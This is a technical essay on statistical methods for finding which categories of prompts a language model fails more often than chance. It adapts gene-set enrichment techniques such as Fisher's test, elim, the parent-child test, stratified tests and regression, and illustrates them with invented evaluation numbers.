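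An analyst can still test error types by using the 300 failures as the background set. Fisher's test then shows whether miscalculations are more common among the 32 unit conversion failures than among the other 268. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues made a similar comparison on MMLU-Pro and found factual errors unusually common in health questions, even more so than in history. If two models answered the same prompts, the analyst can also compare the number of prompts on which each made a given error. On one set of benchmarks, Gemini 1.5 Pro made fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash.

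The labels are fairly unstable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and checked 100 pairs of old and new labels by hand. In 25% of the pairs, the two labels described different errors. Most of the other pairs differed only in their level of detail.

### Categories suggested by the failures

An analyst who reads the failures may turn a recurring theme into a category of input, such as "prompts that mention cooking". This category includes prompts the model passes as well as prompts it fails, so the enrichment test can be run on it. But testing the category on the same failures that suggested it is circular and makes the p-value too small.

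Suppose the invented prompts have 1,000 features that are unrelated to failure, such as a mention of cooking, and that 20 prompts share each feature. On average, the model fails three of those 20. By chance, about one of the 1,000 features will have nine or more failures, at least three times the average. Someone reading the failures is likely to notice that feature. Fisher's test would then give it a p-value of about 0.001, calculated as if the analyst had chosen the feature before seeing the failures.

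A held-out split fixes this:

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves.
2. Use the failures in the first half to propose categories, and write a rule for which prompts belong to each.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the results apply the rules to the second half.
4. Run the test on the second half only.

A feature that stood out by chance should have a failure rate of around 15% in the second half, while a real weakness should show up again. If the unit conversion prompts split evenly, the second half has 40 of them with 16 failures, and the p-value is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is still strong evidence but far weaker than the 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ from the full set. For arithmetic, the p-value rises from 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ to just under 0.01, which may not be significant after correcting for many categories.

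Related prompts have to stay in the same half. Otherwise, one badly worded template could suggest a category in the first half and confirm it in the second.

### When the search writes the prompts

Some tools write new prompts in order to find failures. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe one of them in *ProbeLLM*. It starts from benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong, and a second language model, the generator, writes new questions based on them. Each new question is either a close variation on an earlier one or a question on a different topic. To decide which earlier question to build on, the search gives each candidate a score:

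score = E/N + β × √(ln M / N)

Here N is the number of times the search has built on the candidate or its descendants, E is the number of resulting questions the model failed, and M is the value of N for the question one level up. The first term favours areas where the model has failed often, and the second favours areas the search has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between them.

This is an efficient way to find failures, but the failure rate depends on both the search and the model being tested. On four of the five benchmarks that supplied starting questions, deeper searches produced higher failure rates. The rate also depended on the generator, the model that writes the questions. With starting questions from the benchmark MMLU, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 28% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 67% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is the weaker of these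 two generators, so this result does not fit Huang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger generators expose more failures. Some of the extra failures may come from faulty questions.

An over-representation test needs a set of prompts that doesn't depend on the results, and this kind of search doesn't provide one. If the model fails a few early chemistry questions, the search writes more of them, which is partly why chemistry takes up more of the failure list. Many of the questions are also variations on one another, so they aren't independent.

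ProbeLLM then clusters only the failures, using a description of what went wrong in each. Huang and colleagues call the resulting groups failure modes, but because of how they are formed, they are closer to types of error than to categories of input. However, the language model that writes the final description of a large group is also given similar questions that the tested model got right, which should help it describe which questions cause trouble. An evaluator could use the description to define a category of input, then test that category on a fixed set of new prompts chosen without looking at the model's results.

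### How labelling mistakes dilute a category

Even labels fixed in advance will contain mistakes. A labeller's sensitivity is the share of true members that get the label, and its specificity is the share of non-members that don't. Suppose a language model labels each of the 2,000 invented prompts as involving unit conversion or not, with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

| | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
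|---|---|---|---|
| True members that get the label (80% of 80) | 64 | 25.6 | 40% |
| Non-members that get the label (3% of 1,920) | 57.6 | 8.0 | 14% |
| Labelled category | 121.6 | 33.6 | 28% |

The failure rate appears to be 28% when it is really 40%, and fold enrichment drops from 2.7 to 1.8. The p-value rises from 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁴.

Nearly all of the dilution comes from the 3% of non-members that get the label. If the labeller missed 20% of the true members but added no others, the category would shrink to 64 prompts and its failure rate would still be 40%. Only 4% of the prompts involve unit conversion, so wrongly labelling 3% of the rest produces a category with almost as many false members as true ones. Arithmetic is a larger category, so the same labeller would reduce its fold enrichment only from 1.6 to 1.4.

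An analyst who knows the labeller's accuracy can undo the dilution:

true count = (labelled count − (1 − specificity) × total) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (121.6 − 60)/0.77 = 80 members in the category and (33.6 − 9)/0.77, or about 32, failures among them. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the specificity. An analyst who believed the specificity was 98% instead of 97% would get a failure rate of 34% instead of 40%. Measuring specificity to within about one percentage point takes roughly 300 hand-labelled non-members.

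These calculations assume that the labeller makes mistakes equally often on passed and failed prompts. Such mistakes hide real weaknesses but don't tend to create false ones. But a labeller who can see the results may be quicker to apply the label to a failure. Suppose a category of 80 prompts has a failure rate of 15%, the same as the base rate, and the labeller finds all 80 but also wrongly labels 3% of the other passes and 10% of the other failures. The category will then seem to fail at 26%, or 1.7 times the base rate, although the model has no weakness there.

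Published accuracy checks usually measure only the share of assigned labels that are correct. In Moayeri and colleagues' study, other language models judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's skill labels relevant, and people judged 95.7% of a smaller sample relevant. In the table above, only 53% of the unit conversion labels are correct. If 94% were, the category would seem to fail at about 38%, close to the true rate. But Moayeri and colleagues' check did not look for skills that GPT-4o had missed. To make sure that the checkers weren't approving everything, they mixed in skills that didn't belong. All of these were unlike any skill on the prompt's list. Checkers can more easily tell that a recipe question doesn't involve reading a treble clef than whether it involves unit conversion or only multiplication.

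### When people and judges disagree

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* compared labels from Claude Sonnet 5 with labels from people. The paper concerns compositional collapse, an error in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and later drops or misuses it. Claude checked answers from twelve models in eleven languages for evidence of this error and two others.

The analysis counted each failure only under the first error type that matched, though 50.1% of failures had evidence for more than one type. The share of failures labeled compositional collapse therefore ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order in which the analysis checked the types. Compositional collapse was the most common error in all twelve models under the original order, but checking for another type first changed the most common error in eleven of them.

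Native speakers of each language then reviewed 179 of the answers, and a second group reviewed the 142 that the first had judged incorrect. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Raters | Question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and first reviewers | Is the answer correct? | 0.932 |
| Judge and first reviewers | Is it compositional collapse? | 0.093 |
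| First and second reviewers | Is it compositional collapse? | 0.659 |
| Judge and second reviewers | Is it compositional collapse? | 0.147 |
| Judge with the reviewers' instructions, and second reviewers | Is it compositional collapse? | 0.636 |

The first three rows suggest that people can apply the category fairly consistently and that the judge was the outlier. The last two rows, which cover the same 106 answers, suggest that its instructions were the cause. Given the reviewers' instructions, the same judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. Under the original instructions, the judge had a broader definition and had to look for every type of error in every answer. The reviewers answered one yes/no question and had an example to work from. The experiment changed all of this at once, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

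Labels for input categories may be easier to get right, because a reader can usually tell from the text whether a prompt asks for a unit conversion, though whether it "requires planning" is more a matter of interpretation. For a category like that, an evaluator could have two people label a sample independently, and give the language model the same instructions only if they agree.

The disagreements also exposed a faulty problem in the benchmark. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", and the question asks what percentage of all the puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", but the answer key still counts all 702 of Ibrahim's puppies as spotted, giving 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali text supports 99 out of 900, or 11%, which is what the models answered in Bengali. All twelve models scored 0% in both languages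 on this problem and on a second version with the same defect. The judge found compositional collapse in 27 of 32 of these answers, while the two groups of reviewers found it in 4 and 8.

An over-representation test would have reported the translation error as a weakness in Bengali, although the models answered the question as written. An automatic check that compared the numbers across translations also missed the error, because the number 13 was still there. An evaluator should therefore read the failed prompts in a significant category before reporting it, and check any translations against the original.

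### Carrying the uncertainty into the test

Instead of deciding whether each prompt belongs to a category, an analyst can give it a probability of belonging. Vêncio and Shmulevich (2018), in *ProbCD*, developed a test for genes that works this way. It fills the two-by-two table with expected counts, so a failed prompt with a 40% chance of belonging adds 0.4 to the category's failures and 0.6 to the failures outside it. With a and b as the failures inside and outside the category, and c and d as the passes, the strength of the association is:

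γ = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

The statistic γ is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is as strong as possible. The p-value comes from shuffling the results among the genes or prompts many times and recomputing γ each time, which again assumes that they are independent.

In one invented example, 20 of 100 genes each have a 40% chance of belonging to a category, and ten of those 20 make up the entire gene list. A rule that accepts only labels with a probability above 50% would leave the category empty, but ProbCD finds a strong association, with γ = 0.87 and a p-value below 10⁻⁴. In another example, all 100 genes in a cluster carry a label, but 90 of the labels have only a 1% chance of being right. An ordinary test finds very strong enrichment, whereas ProbCD gives a p-value of 0.42.

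ProbCD also accepts probabilities for the results, so an evaluator could use each prompt's failure rate over repeated attempts instead of choosing a pass/fail cut-off. Vêncio and Shmulevich tried this with yeast genes that each had a probability of being active in a regular cycle. For one category related to cell division, the ordinary test gave p-values from 0.065 to 1.0 depending on the cut-off, and ProbCD gave 0.009. They chose the example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't prove that ProbCD is more accurate in general.

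ProbCD doesn't undo the dilution caused by false members. With the imperfect unit conversion labels from earlier, a labelled prompt has a 53% chance of belonging to the category and an unlabelled one about 0.9%. The category's failure rate in the expected table is 25%, further from the true 40% than the 28% from the yes/no labels. Because there are only two different probabilities, the p-value is the same as from Fisher's test on the yes/no labels. ProbCD is useful when the labeller is surer about some prompts than others, for example when all ten labelling runs put one prompt in the category and only four do so for another. The evaluator would still need to check against human labels that prompts put in the category by four runs in ten belong there about 40% of the time.

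## Separating a parent category's failures from its child's

Even with perfect labels, a category can look like a weakness only because the model often fails a narrower category inside it. Arithmetic is significant in the invented evaluation, but it contains unit conversion, and separate Fisher's tests can't show whether the model has any trouble with the rest of arithmetic.

The overlap follows from the Gene Ontology's true path rule, under which a gene that belongs to a term also belongs to every broader term above it. Evaluators need the same rule and may have to enforce it themselves, because a language model that tags a prompt "unit conversion" can easily omit the tag "arithmetic". Under this rule, every failure in a narrow category also counts as a failure in each category above it.

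Suppose the invented evaluation also has a category "mathematics" with 600 prompts, made up of the 200 arithmetic prompts and 400 others. The model fails 14% of those 400, the same rate as for all prompts outside arithmetic.

| Prompts tested | Failures | Expected | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | 32 of 80 | 12 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Arithmetic | 48 of 200 | 30 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mathematics | 104 of 600 | 90 | 0.03 |
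| Arithmetic without unit conversion | 16 of 120 | 18 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics without unit conversion | 72 of 520 | 78 | 0.82 |

The model has only one weakness, although it appears to have three at a cut-off of 0.05. The 120 arithmetic prompts outside unit conversion have slightly fewer failures than expected by chance.

A child category can also be significant only because its parent is. Suppose the model fails about 24% of every kind of arithmetic prompt, with 19 failures among the 80 unit conversion prompts and 29 among the other 120. Unit conversion then has a p-value of 0.023, although the model is no worse at it than at the rest of arithmetic. Grossmann, Bauer and colleagues call this the inheritance problem in *An Improved Statistic for Detecting Over-Represented Gene Ontology Annotations in Gene Sets* (2006). A good method should report unit conversion in the original example and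 arithmetic in this one.

### Elim and the conditional hypergeometric test

The simplest way to stop significance from spreading upwards is to take the child's prompts out of the parent before testing the parent. This is how elim works, one of two algorithms introduced by Alexa, Rahnenführer and Lengauer (2006), in *Improved scoring of functional groups from gene expression data*:

1. Test the narrowest categories.
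2. If a category's p-value is below a chosen cut-off, mark it as significant and remove its prompts from every category above it.
3. Move up one level and test the categories there with the prompts they have left.
4. Repeat until the top.

With a cut-off of 0.01, elim marks unit conversion as significant and removes its 80 prompts from arithmetic. The remaining 120 prompts have a p-value of 0.74, so elim reports only unit conversion. This calculation keeps the 80 prompts in the background set. Removing them from it would give 16.8 expected failures in the rest of arithmetic and a p-value of 0.62, so elim would still report only unit conversion. In the even case, unit conversion's p-value of 0.023 is above the cut-off, so elim removes nothing and reports only arithmetic, with its original p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴.

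On real data, elim can change a p-value by several orders of magnitude. Alexa and Rahnenführer's (2008) guide to their software, *Gene set enrichment analysis with topGO*, compares genes in two types of leukaemia. By the time elim reached the broadest terms, it had removed 97 of the 2,071 genes. "Regulation of T cell activation" had 12 of its 19 genes on the list, when about two were expected. Its p-value was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ when the term was tested on its own and 0.005 under elim, because narrower terms had already accounted for some of its genes.

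Falcon and Gentleman's conditional hypergeometric test (2007) closely resembles elim. It also starts with the narrowest categories, but before it tests a parent, it removes only the members of that parent's significant children. For unit conversion and arithmetic, it gives the same result as elim. In *Query about the conditional hypergeometric test in GOstats package*, a support forum thread, Gentleman explains that the two teams worked independently at about the same time.

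The two methods could give different results one level up. The guide to GOstats from Bioconductor, a project that distributes free software for genomics, mentions removing genes only from a significant term's parent. If the method literally does this, mathematics would keep its unit conversion prompts, because its child arithmetic was no longer significant. Its p-value would then be 0.03 again, whereas elim removes the 80 prompts from every ancestor and gives 0.82. In the guide's leukaemia example, 118 terms had p-values below 0.001 in the standard test and 57 did in the conditional test.

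### Weight

Alexa and colleagues' other algorithm, weight, compares parent and child instead of giving the child the first claim on the failures. Each prompt starts with a weight of 1 in every category it belongs to, and the two-by-two table adds up weights instead of counting prompts. Working from the bottom up, the algorithm compares each category with its children:

1. If a child is more significant than the parent, reduce the weights of the child's prompts in the parent and in all broader categories, then test the parent again.
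2. If a child is less significant than the parent, reduce the weights of its prompts in the child itself, then test the child again.

The size of the reduction depends on how far apart the two p-values are. One version uses the ratio of their logarithms. In the original case, that ratio is 17.6/8.2 = 2.14, so each unit conversion prompt counts as 1/2.14 = 0.47 of a prompt in arithmetic. Arithmetic then has the equivalent of 157 prompts and 31 failures, and its p-value rises to about 0.06. Another version uses the ratio of the p-values themselves, which is about 12,000 here. The unit conversion prompts then count for almost nothing in arithmetic, and the result is almost the same as elim's.

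In the even case, arithmetic is the more significant of the two categories, so the weight algorithm gives the unit conversion prompts less weight when it tests unit conversion. With the logarithmic version, the p-value for unit conversion rises from 0.023 to about 0.09, and only arithmetic remains significant.

Weight needs no cut-off and doesn't automatically prefer the narrower term. In Alexa and Rahnenführer's leukaemia example, "positive regulation of T cell activation" had a p-value of 10⁻⁵ when each term was tested separately. Elim raised it to 0.002 because some of its genes belonged to still narrower significant terms, but weight left it at 10⁻⁵. The topGO software uses a mixture of elim and weight, called weight01, by default, according to its current Bioconductor guide. The guide lists weight as working only with Fisher's test, so an evaluator with graded failure scores would have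 to choose elim or the mixture.

### The parent-child test

Grossmann and colleagues test whether the child has more than its share of the parent's failures. This is the ordinary over-representation test, with the parent's prompts as the background set and the parent's failures as the failure list. Unit conversion makes up 40% of arithmetic, so 19.2 of arithmetic's 48 failures would be expected there by chance. It has 32, which gives a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. In the even case, it has 19 and the p-value is 0.59.

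The parent-child test doesn't remove any prompts from arithmetic, though. If arithmetic sits directly below the full set of prompts, its p-value stays at 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ in both cases. In the original case, the test therefore reports both categories, and a reader could still conclude that the model is weak at arithmetic in general.

| Method | Original case: unit conversion | Original case: arithmetic | Even case: unit conversion | Even case: arithmetic |
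|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Fisher's tests | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.023 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Elim or conditional test, cut-off 0.01 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.74 | 0.023 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Elim or conditional test, cut-off 0.05 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.74 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Weight, with logarithms | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.06 | 0.09 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Parent-child | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.59 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Elim and the conditional test stop significance from spreading up from a child category to its parent, and the parent-child test stops it from spreading down from parent to child. Only the weight method is meant to do both.

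### How the methods did in simulations

Grossmann and colleagues tested their method on artificial gene lists, using 6,456 yeast genes and 3,870 Gene Ontology terms. They built each list to over-represent one of 1,472 chosen terms. Each list contained 100%, 75% or 50% of its term's genes, plus between 0% and 25% of all yeast genes as random noise, for a total of 18 combinations. Any other term that a method reported counted as a false positive.

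The parent-child test did far better than separate tests in every combination when false positives were counted only among the terms below the chosen one. The two methods were about equal when all the terms in the same branch of the ontology were counted. One likely reason is that the wider count includes the chosen term's ancestors, and the parent-child test doesn't stop significance from spreading up to them.

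The design also suits the parent-child test. Each list contained all of the term's genes or a random sample of them, so the term was over-represented evenly across its children, as in the even case. No simulated list had one child accounting for all of its parent's excess, which would have made the parent the false finding. Evaluators can't assume that a model's weaknesses are usually even, and the simulation doesn't show which method would do best on a mixture of even weaknesses and weaknesses confined to one child.

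Alexa and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report that elim and weight detected the relevant terms better than competing methods.

Grossmann and colleagues analysed 300 yeast genes that are active just before a cell copies its DNA. Testing each term separately flagged DNA replication, DNA repair and a wide range of terms below them, including mismatch repair and lagging strand elongation. The parent-child test identified DNA repair and DNA replication as the key terms. Grossmann and colleagues conclude that the data give no reason to single out some of the narrower processes, but they don't claim that these processes are irrelevant.

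### What the corrections cost

**The cut-off can change the parent's p-value.** When each category is tested separately, raising the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.05 changes only which p-values count as significant. With elim or the conditional test, it also changes which prompts the parent loses. In the even case, unit conversion is significant at 0.05, so arithmetic loses 80 prompts and its p-value rises from 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.004. The method then reports both categories, although the model is equally bad at both.

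Even with a fixed cut-off, chance can change the report. Unit conversion needs at least 21 failures to fall below the 0.01 cut-off. If the model's true failure rate on all arithmetic is 24% and the prompts fail independently, unit conversion will have at least 21 failures a little more than a third of the time.

Testing children before their parent can also hide a broad weakness. Suppose arithmetic consisted of two children, each with 100 prompts, 24 failures and a p-value of about 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.05, elim would report both children and leave arithmetic with no prompts to test, so a developer would see two narrow weaknesses instead of one broad one. With a cut-off of 0.005, elim would report only arithmetic.

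Both methods also change what the p-values mean. Elim removes a child's prompts because many of them failed, so what remains of the parent tends to look better than it would by chance. A high p-value for the parent is therefore weak evidence that the rest of it is fine. The parent-child p-value is easier to interpret, but it compares a category with its parent, whereas Fisher's test compares it with the whole prompt set. The parent-child test can therefore flag a category that the model handles better than average. If the model fails 20 of 400 history prompts, and 12 of those failures are among the 100 prompts about dates, it does significantly worse on dates than on other history prompts. Yet its 12% failure rate on dates is below the base rate of 15%. The standard corrections for testing many categories don't account for these changes, so error control on a hierarchy needs its own methods.

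**Comparing with the parent category reduces power for small child categories.** Suppose unit conversion contains six prompts about temperature, and the model fails five of them. The p-value is 0.0004 when we compare these prompts with the whole evaluation, and 0.035 when we compare them with the rest of unit conversion. The higher p-value is fair, because five failures out of six are much less surprising among prompts that fail 40% of the time. But six prompts can't provide strong evidence of a separate problem with temperature.

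Some parent-child comparisons can't be significant, whichever prompts the model fails. For a parent with M prompts and a child with K, the lowest possible p-value is 1/C(M, K), which occurs when the model fails all the child's prompts and none of the parent's others. If the parent has five prompts and the child has four of them, that minimum is 1/5. Grossmann and colleagues found that only 1,472 of their 3,870 terms could reach a p-value below 10⁻⁷, so they limited the simulation to those terms. An evaluator can calculate the minimum for each category before running the model and skip the comparisons where it is above the significance threshold.

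### Categories with several parents

Categories often have more than one parent. For example, unit conversion could belong to both "arithmetic" and "physical quantities". Elim handles this without changes because it removes a significant category's prompts from every category above it. But the parent-child test needs a rule for what to compare the child with.

When a category has several parents, Grossmann and colleagues pool the parents' members and treat the pool as one parent. They considered fixing the number of failures in each parent separately, but parents can overlap in so many ways that the calculation becomes extremely difficult. Suppose unit conversion has a second parent, physical quantities, which contains the 80 unit conversion prompts and 100 others. None of those 100 are arithmetic prompts, and the model fails 14 of them. The pool then has 300 prompts and 62 failures, so we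 would expect about 16.5 failures in unit conversion by chance, compared with the 32 observed.

Another version uses only the members that all the parents share. In this example, the parents share only unit conversion, so it would have nothing to be compared with. The pooled version is usually more practical, but its result depends on which parents the category designer included. Adding a large, easy parent lowers the expected count and makes the child look worse.

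None of these methods properly handles categories that overlap without one containing the other, such as "arithmetic" and "recipes". Handling them requires a statistical model that fits all categories together.

### Grouping and trimming terms

Another approach keeps the ordinary tests and changes the list of categories, either before or after testing. Lewin and Grieve (2006), in *Grouping Gene Ontology terms to improve the assessment of gene set enrichment*, group related terms before testing. They argue that elim, weight and the parent-child test make results easier to interpret but don't increase power, because each test uses fewer genes. Grouping reduces the number of tests and puts more genes in each.

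One study ran enrichment tests on data from mice that lacked a gene linked to insulin resistance. The Gene Ontology's branch for biological processes had about 4,100 terms at the time, and none was significant after correction (the lowest corrected p-value was 0.27). Software then sorted the terms into 258 groups, based on the genes they shared and their positions in the hierarchy. Three groups were significant, with corrected p-values of 0.006, 0.006 and 0.031.

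The three groups probably overlap too much to count as separate findings. The "immune response" group contained 42 of the 48 terms in the group for responses to pests, pathogens and parasites, and 28 of the 32 in the group for responses to wounding. The groups were also broad, as Lewin and Grieve acknowledge. Grouping could help an evaluator with hundreds of skill tags from a language model. It would help less with 30 categories, and a group that combined unit conversion with the rest of arithmetic would hide the most useful result.

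Trimming comes after the tests and removes categories that add little to the ones below them. *GO Trimming* (Jantzen, Sutherland and colleagues, 2011) starts with the smallest significant term and works upwards. Its strict form removes a parent only if it has no altered genes beyond those in a significant child. The softer form removes a parent with up to 40% more altered genes than the child. On a list of 90 significant terms from salmon infested with sea lice, the strict rule removed 19 terms and the softer rule removed 34, or 36 when the limit was raised to 50%. If a term lies on several paths, the method removes it only when a single descendant lies on all of the same paths and makes it redundant.

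In the original case, arithmetic has 48 failures and unit conversion has 32, so arithmetic has exactly 50% more. Trimming would keep arithmetic at a 40% threshold and remove it at 50%. The rule uses the number of extra failures, 16, but not the number of prompts they came from, 120. If they had come from just 20 prompts, the rest of arithmetic would have had an 80% failure rate, but the result of trimming would have been the same. Trimming therefore shortens the list without showing whether the parent has a problem of its own.

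*RedundancyMiner* (Zeeberg, Liu and colleagues, 2011) merges significant categories instead of deleting them. Zeeberg and colleagues estimate that redundancy can easily triple the number of significant categories. For each pair, their program uses Fisher's test to measure how strongly the two gene sets overlap, then combines categories that all overlap strongly with one another. This reduced 73 significant categories from a study of mouse retinas to 38. The program also finds redundant pairs that aren't parent and child, and a category can be part of several merged groups. They prefer this to starting with a shortened list of broad terms, because a fixed list can't adapt to the data and leaves out details that a biologist may want to look up.

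Ultsch and Lötsch (2014), in *Functional Abstraction as a Method to Discover Knowledge in Gene Ontologies*, choose a few of the significant terms as "headlines" for people to read. They score each term partly by how much information it carries, and that part of the score is highest when the term covers about 37% of the gene list. For 119 genes linked to hearing loss, they reduced 71 significant terms to five headlines. On the invented evaluation, the information score would favour mathematics (35% of the failures) over arithmetic (16%) and unit conversion (11%). Mathematics describes many of the failures, but the model isn't generally weak at it. Headlines are therefore useful for summarising a long report but a poor guide to what to fix.

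### The narrowest failing category or the broadest

A developer usually wants to know the broadest category in which the model fails throughout. If the model fails 24% of prompts throughout arithmetic and the report lists only unit conversion, the developer may add training examples about units and leave the failure rate on the other 120 prompts unchanged. If the model fails only at unit conversion and the report lists arithmetic, most of the new training data will cover skills the model already has. *EvalTree*, which sorts prompts into a tree, needs its own rule for choosing which level to report.

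The choice of category also depends on the purpose. Someone writing a warning for users might choose the narrow category even when the model also does poorly on its parent, because "fails 40% of unit conversions" is easier to act on than "fails 24% of arithmetic". But a developer should have evidence about the rest of arithmetic too before removing a model from all numerical work.

Two tests can largely separate a parent category's failures from its child's, though no single p-value can. One tests the parent's prompts, excluding the child's, against the prompts outside the parent. The other tests the child's prompts against the rest of the parent's.

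| | Child is worse than the rest of the parent | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the parent is worse than other prompts** | Report both, with their failure rates | Report the parent |
| **No clear difference** | Report the child | Not enough evidence to choose |

In the original case, the model fails 13.3% of the remaining arithmetic prompts and 14% of prompts outside arithmetic, but it does clearly worse on unit conversion than on the rest of arithmetic, so the report should name unit conversion. In the even case, the model fails 24.2% of the remaining arithmetic prompts and does no worse on unit conversion, so the report should name arithmetic. Unlike elim, this approach doesn't depend on whether the child passed a cut-off on its own. It still assumes that prompts fail independently, so an evaluator with families of related prompts should shuffle whole families in both comparisons.

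"No clear difference" can also mean that there were too few prompts to detect one. With 16 failures in 120 prompts, the 95% interval for the failure rate on the rest of arithmetic runs from about 8% to 21%, so the model could still be noticeably worse at it than at other subjects. An evaluator can settle the question by writing more prompts. About 500 independent arithmetic prompts without unit conversions would narrow the interval to roughly three percentage points on either side.

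## Overlapping categories and differences in prompt difficulty

Elim and the parent-child test only work when one category contains the other. A language category and a subject category, such as Spanish prompts and medical prompts, overlap without either containing the other. A second invented evaluation also has 2,000 prompts, of which 400 are in Spanish, 400 are medical and 200 are both. The model fails 30% of the Spanish prompts and 10% of the others, regardless of subject.

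| Failures | Spanish | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 80 of 400 |
| Other subjects | 60 of 200 | 140 of 1,400 | 200 of 1,600 |
| Total | 120 of 400 | 160 of 1,600 | 280 of 2,000 |

The model fails on 80 medical prompts, whereas we would expect 56 by chance at the base failure rate of 14%. This gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. Spanish, rather than medical content, accounts for the whole excess. Half of the medical prompts are in Spanish, compared with one in eight of the rest.

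### Splitting the prompts by language

A stratified test compares medical prompts with non-medical prompts separately within each language group, then adds up the results. Half of the Spanish prompts are medical, so we would expect 60 of the 120 Spanish failures to be medical. One in eight of the non-Spanish prompts is medical, so we would expect 20 of their 160 failures to be medical. The expected total is 80, which matches the number of medical failures observed.

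The Mantel–Haenszel test turns this comparison into a z-score:

z = Σ (kₛ − nₛKₛ/Nₛ) / √(Σ Vₛ)

The sums run over the groups. Kₛ, nₛ, kₛ and Nₛ are the usual four counts within group s, and Vₛ is the variance of the hypergeometric distribution for that group. For medical prompts, z is 0. Spanish prompts still fail more often than expected when we split by subject instead, with 120 failures compared with an expected 65. An analyst can also run the test by shuffling the "medical" labels within each language group.

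Pooling can also hide a real pattern. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used the geometry of a model's internal representations to predict which topics the model would get wrong in each language. Within single languages, the predictor was consistently related to accuracy, often moderately or strongly. The relationship was weak when the analysis pooled all the languages, because languages differ in how hard they are overall.

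Splitting stops working when there are many categories. Ten yes/no labels define 1,024 groups, with only about two prompts in each. Splitting also fails when two categories overlap almost completely. If 390 of the 400 medical prompts were in Spanish, the comparison would depend on ten Spanish prompts about other subjects and ten medical prompts in other languages. No statistical method can fix this shortage, but the benchmark's designers could write more prompts of those two kinds.

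### Logistic regression on all the labels

Logistic regression handles many categories by giving each one a coefficient and fitting them together:

log(odds of failure) = b₀ + b₁ × Spanish + b₂ × medical + …

Each label is 1 if the prompt belongs to the category and 0 otherwise. In the example, b₁ is 1.35, so being in Spanish multiplies the odds of failure by 3.9. The medical coefficient is exactly 0. Each coefficient compares prompts that differ in one label and share all the others, so the regression can separate overlapping categories as long as enough prompts have one label without the other.

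*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) used a similar regression to separate three categories that are crossed by design: the language of the instructions, the language of the content and the language of the required answer. A test on a single "Spanish" label would have mixed these together. The regression predicts the success rate instead of the log-odds, and it includes a term for every model and every underlying task, which adjusts for differences in ability and difficulty. Requiring an answer in Spanish instead of English lowered the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, and requiring Chinese lowered it by 11.3. The language of the instructions made almost no difference.

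Related prompts cause the same problem here as in a test of a single category. That paper clusters its standard errors by task, and *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of implied meaning, clusters its logistic regressions by test item.

### Penalties for large sets of categories

With hundreds of skill tags, ordinary regression gives unstable coefficients. The lasso adds a penalty for the total size of the coefficients, which pushes weak ones to exactly zero and leaves a short list of categories. *CEA*, a paper on finding combinations of gene sets, includes a lasso method called SLPR in its comparison of existing methods. For one model's evaluation, each prompt would be a row of data and each category would be a column. However, when two tags cover nearly the same prompts, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily.

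A related method, the group lasso, keeps or drops whole groups of predictors. Zeng and Breheny (2018), in *Overlapping group logistic regression with applications to genetic pathway selection*, apply it to data in which the rows are tissue samples, the columns are genes and the groups are pathways. The ordinary group lasso fails when groups overlap. If it drops pathway B, it sets the coefficients of all of B's genes to zero, including those that B shares with an important pathway A. The solution, which Zeng and Breheny take from earlier work, is to give a shared gene a separate coefficient in each of its pathways. The gene's total effect is the sum of these coefficients, and the penalty is:

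λ × Σ √Kⱼ × ‖γⱼ‖

Here γⱼ contains the coefficients for pathway j, Kⱼ is the number of genes in it, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Dropping B now doesn't change A's share of each gene.

Zeng and Breheny simulated 15 overlapping groups, five of which mattered, and used the overlapping group lasso and GSEA to pick five groups each. On average, 77% of the lasso's picks were correct, compared with 79% of GSEA's. The lasso tended to pick smaller groups. It was no better than GSEA at finding the right groups, but it also produces a model that can make predictions.

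This method has limited use in evaluations because each row would have to be a model, so an evaluation of one model gives only one row. An evaluator with results from a hundred models could use it to find which categories of prompts distinguish the models trained in a new way from the others.

### Model-based gene set analysis

Bauer, Gagneur and Robinson took a different approach in 2010 with model-based gene set analysis (MGSA). They describe how a gene list might have come about, then work backwards from the list to the categories that probably produced it. In terms of prompts, the assumed process has three steps:

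1. Each category is "active", meaning that the model has a weakness there, with a small probability p.
2. A prompt is affected if it belongs to at least one active category.
3. The model fails an unaffected prompt with probability α and passes an affected one with probability β.

For any choice of active categories, the probability of the observed results is:

α^a × (1 − α)^b × β^c × (1 − β)^d

Here a is the number of unaffected prompts that the model fails, b is the number of unaffected prompts it passes, c is the number of affected prompts it passes, and d is the number of affected prompts it fails. Because p is small, each extra active category lowers the overall probability, so the method favors the fewest categories that explain the list well.

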